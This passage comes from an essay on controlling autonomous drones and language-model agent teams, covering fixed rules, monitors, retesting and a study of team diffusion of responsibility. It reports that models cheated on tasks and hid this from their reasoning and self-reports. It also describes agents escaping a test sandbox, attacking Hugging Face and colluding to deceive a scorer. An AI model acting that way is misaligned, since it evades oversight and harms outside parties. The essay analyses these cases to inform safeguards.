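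Engineers can also surround the learned part with fixed rules. For example, the autopilot could block any descent below 60 metres within 100 metres of a building on the map, whatever the trained software outputs. Engineers can prove that the autopilot follows this rule without understanding the trained software. The rule refers to buildings, which the autopilot can look up, instead of civilians, whom it would have to learn to recognise. As a result, it protects a family in a courtyard but not a shepherd in a field, and it also blocks a harmless low pass over an empty barn.

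Monitoring can catch some of what the fixed rules miss, as long as the monitor does not rely on the machine's own account. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI instead had a second language model review the full record of each run. AISI checked this monitor against cases that people had identified, and warns that it may still miss some.

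The value of a monitor depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the machine it watches. If the drone violates the rule on 1% of flights and the monitor stops nine out of ten violations, the violation rate falls to 0.1%. But if engineers trained both on the same photographs, they will probably overlook the same people, and the rate may stay close to 1%.

The remaining response is to test again after every update. Testing each monthly update with 300 flights would take 3,600 flights a year, so most would probably have to be simulated. Testers also need to keep some scenarios hidden from the developers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. An army that can't retest that often could update the drone less often, but known faults would then go unfixed for longer.

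A team design pattern could include these safeguards in its requirements. For the village drone, the entry might specify the software version, the permitted terrain and hours, the minimum altitude near buildings, the monitor, and the changes that require a new trial. If the drone's software no longer matched the entry, the pattern would not apply until someone repeated the tests.

### One manager and eight coders

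Designers can also influence a language-model agent through the role they give it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams running on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In their programming tasks, an agent acting as project manager split the work among eight coding agents, which could not message each other. They repeated this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

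One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The task was designed so that they could not meet both goals and had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445.

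Software written by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for the next two, and 5 points or less for the two least capable.

The second programming task was to recommend news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on the other.

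The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the results for the sepsis task.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A safety lead, plus a written safety specification from the manager | Brought teams up to the single-agent level on all five models |
| A safety lead only | Worked on three models, uneven on two |
| A safety specification only | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
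| A group chat | Partial improvement on two models |
| Review of each coder's work by other agents, even with instructions to look for safety problems | Did not close the gap |
| Telling every coder that they are personally responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
| Telling coders to report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |

The safety lead, one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file, including other coders' files. On the news task, combining the lead with the specification was again the most reliable change, though it only partly closed the gap for one model.

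To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it harmed patients or to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to others. On the sepsis task, single agents had a 24-point advantage across the models, which shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well, since the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model.

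The safety score needs careful interpretation, because software that treats every patient would catch every case but spend four times the budget. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their target, so the experiment measured whether dividing the work changes a decision. It can't show whether the single agent balanced lives and money correctly.

Assigning roles in a team design pattern gives a designer more control over language-model agents than over programmed machines. The text of the role is part of what produces a language-model agent's behaviour, so the designer can change the behaviour by rewriting that text. With a programmed drone, the role shown in the diagram only describes what the drone already does.

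Patterns mainly serve to divide up work, but this division can also cause harm. Suppose one agent plans a drone's route, another detects people and a third selects photographs. To avoid false alarms, the detector reports only people it is almost certain about, and the planner flies low wherever it gets no report. The drone then flies low over half the village, even though each agent has done its own job. The sepsis results support making it a separate task to notice problems, as van der Waa and colleagues did, and suggest giving that task to one named agent with the authority to change the others' work. Making every agent responsible, or adding a channel for reporting concerns, was not enough.

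A role is still an instruction, and the agent may follow it badly. The safety lead worked inconsistently on two of the five models, so each new model needs its own test in the role. The lead also ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it could miss the same problems they do.

The teams contained no humans, so it is not known whether a soldier could do the job as well. The safety lead could run the complete program and rewrite it before anyone used it. A soldier would need similar access and time before the mission, because a few seconds of camera footage would not show how the route planner and the detector affect each other.

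### Ability and justified trust

In 2024, van Diggelen and colleagues thought teaming could not yet work as a form of control because machines were not good enough at understanding what others know and intend, communicating suitably and managing interdependent tasks.

For software tasks, this judgement is out of date. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the manager explored the existing code, divided the project into eight parts and briefed the coders, who produced a program without human help. Agents have also organised themselves on a much larger scale. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment for a computer-security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking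 for ways to deceive the test's scoring program.

Neither case involved human teammates or robots, so the house search with two soldiers and two robot dogs remains a harder test. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues, still lists role allocation, explainability and benchmarks among the main challenges. Its co-authors include researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory.

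Van Diggelen and colleagues also required justified trust, which greater ability does not provide. The 1,200 agents coordinated well, but against the wishes of the people who ran the test. AISI warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they don't cheat more often.

A few successes justify less trust than they seem to. Fifty house searches without a false report would feel like a long record to the soldiers, but even if the searches were independent, the robot could still make a false report in up to about 6% of future ones. A software update would make that estimate unreliable. The soldiers would have better grounds for trust if they also knew how the current version had performed in hundreds of varied trials, including how often it mistook a resident for a fighter and whether it reported its uncertainty.
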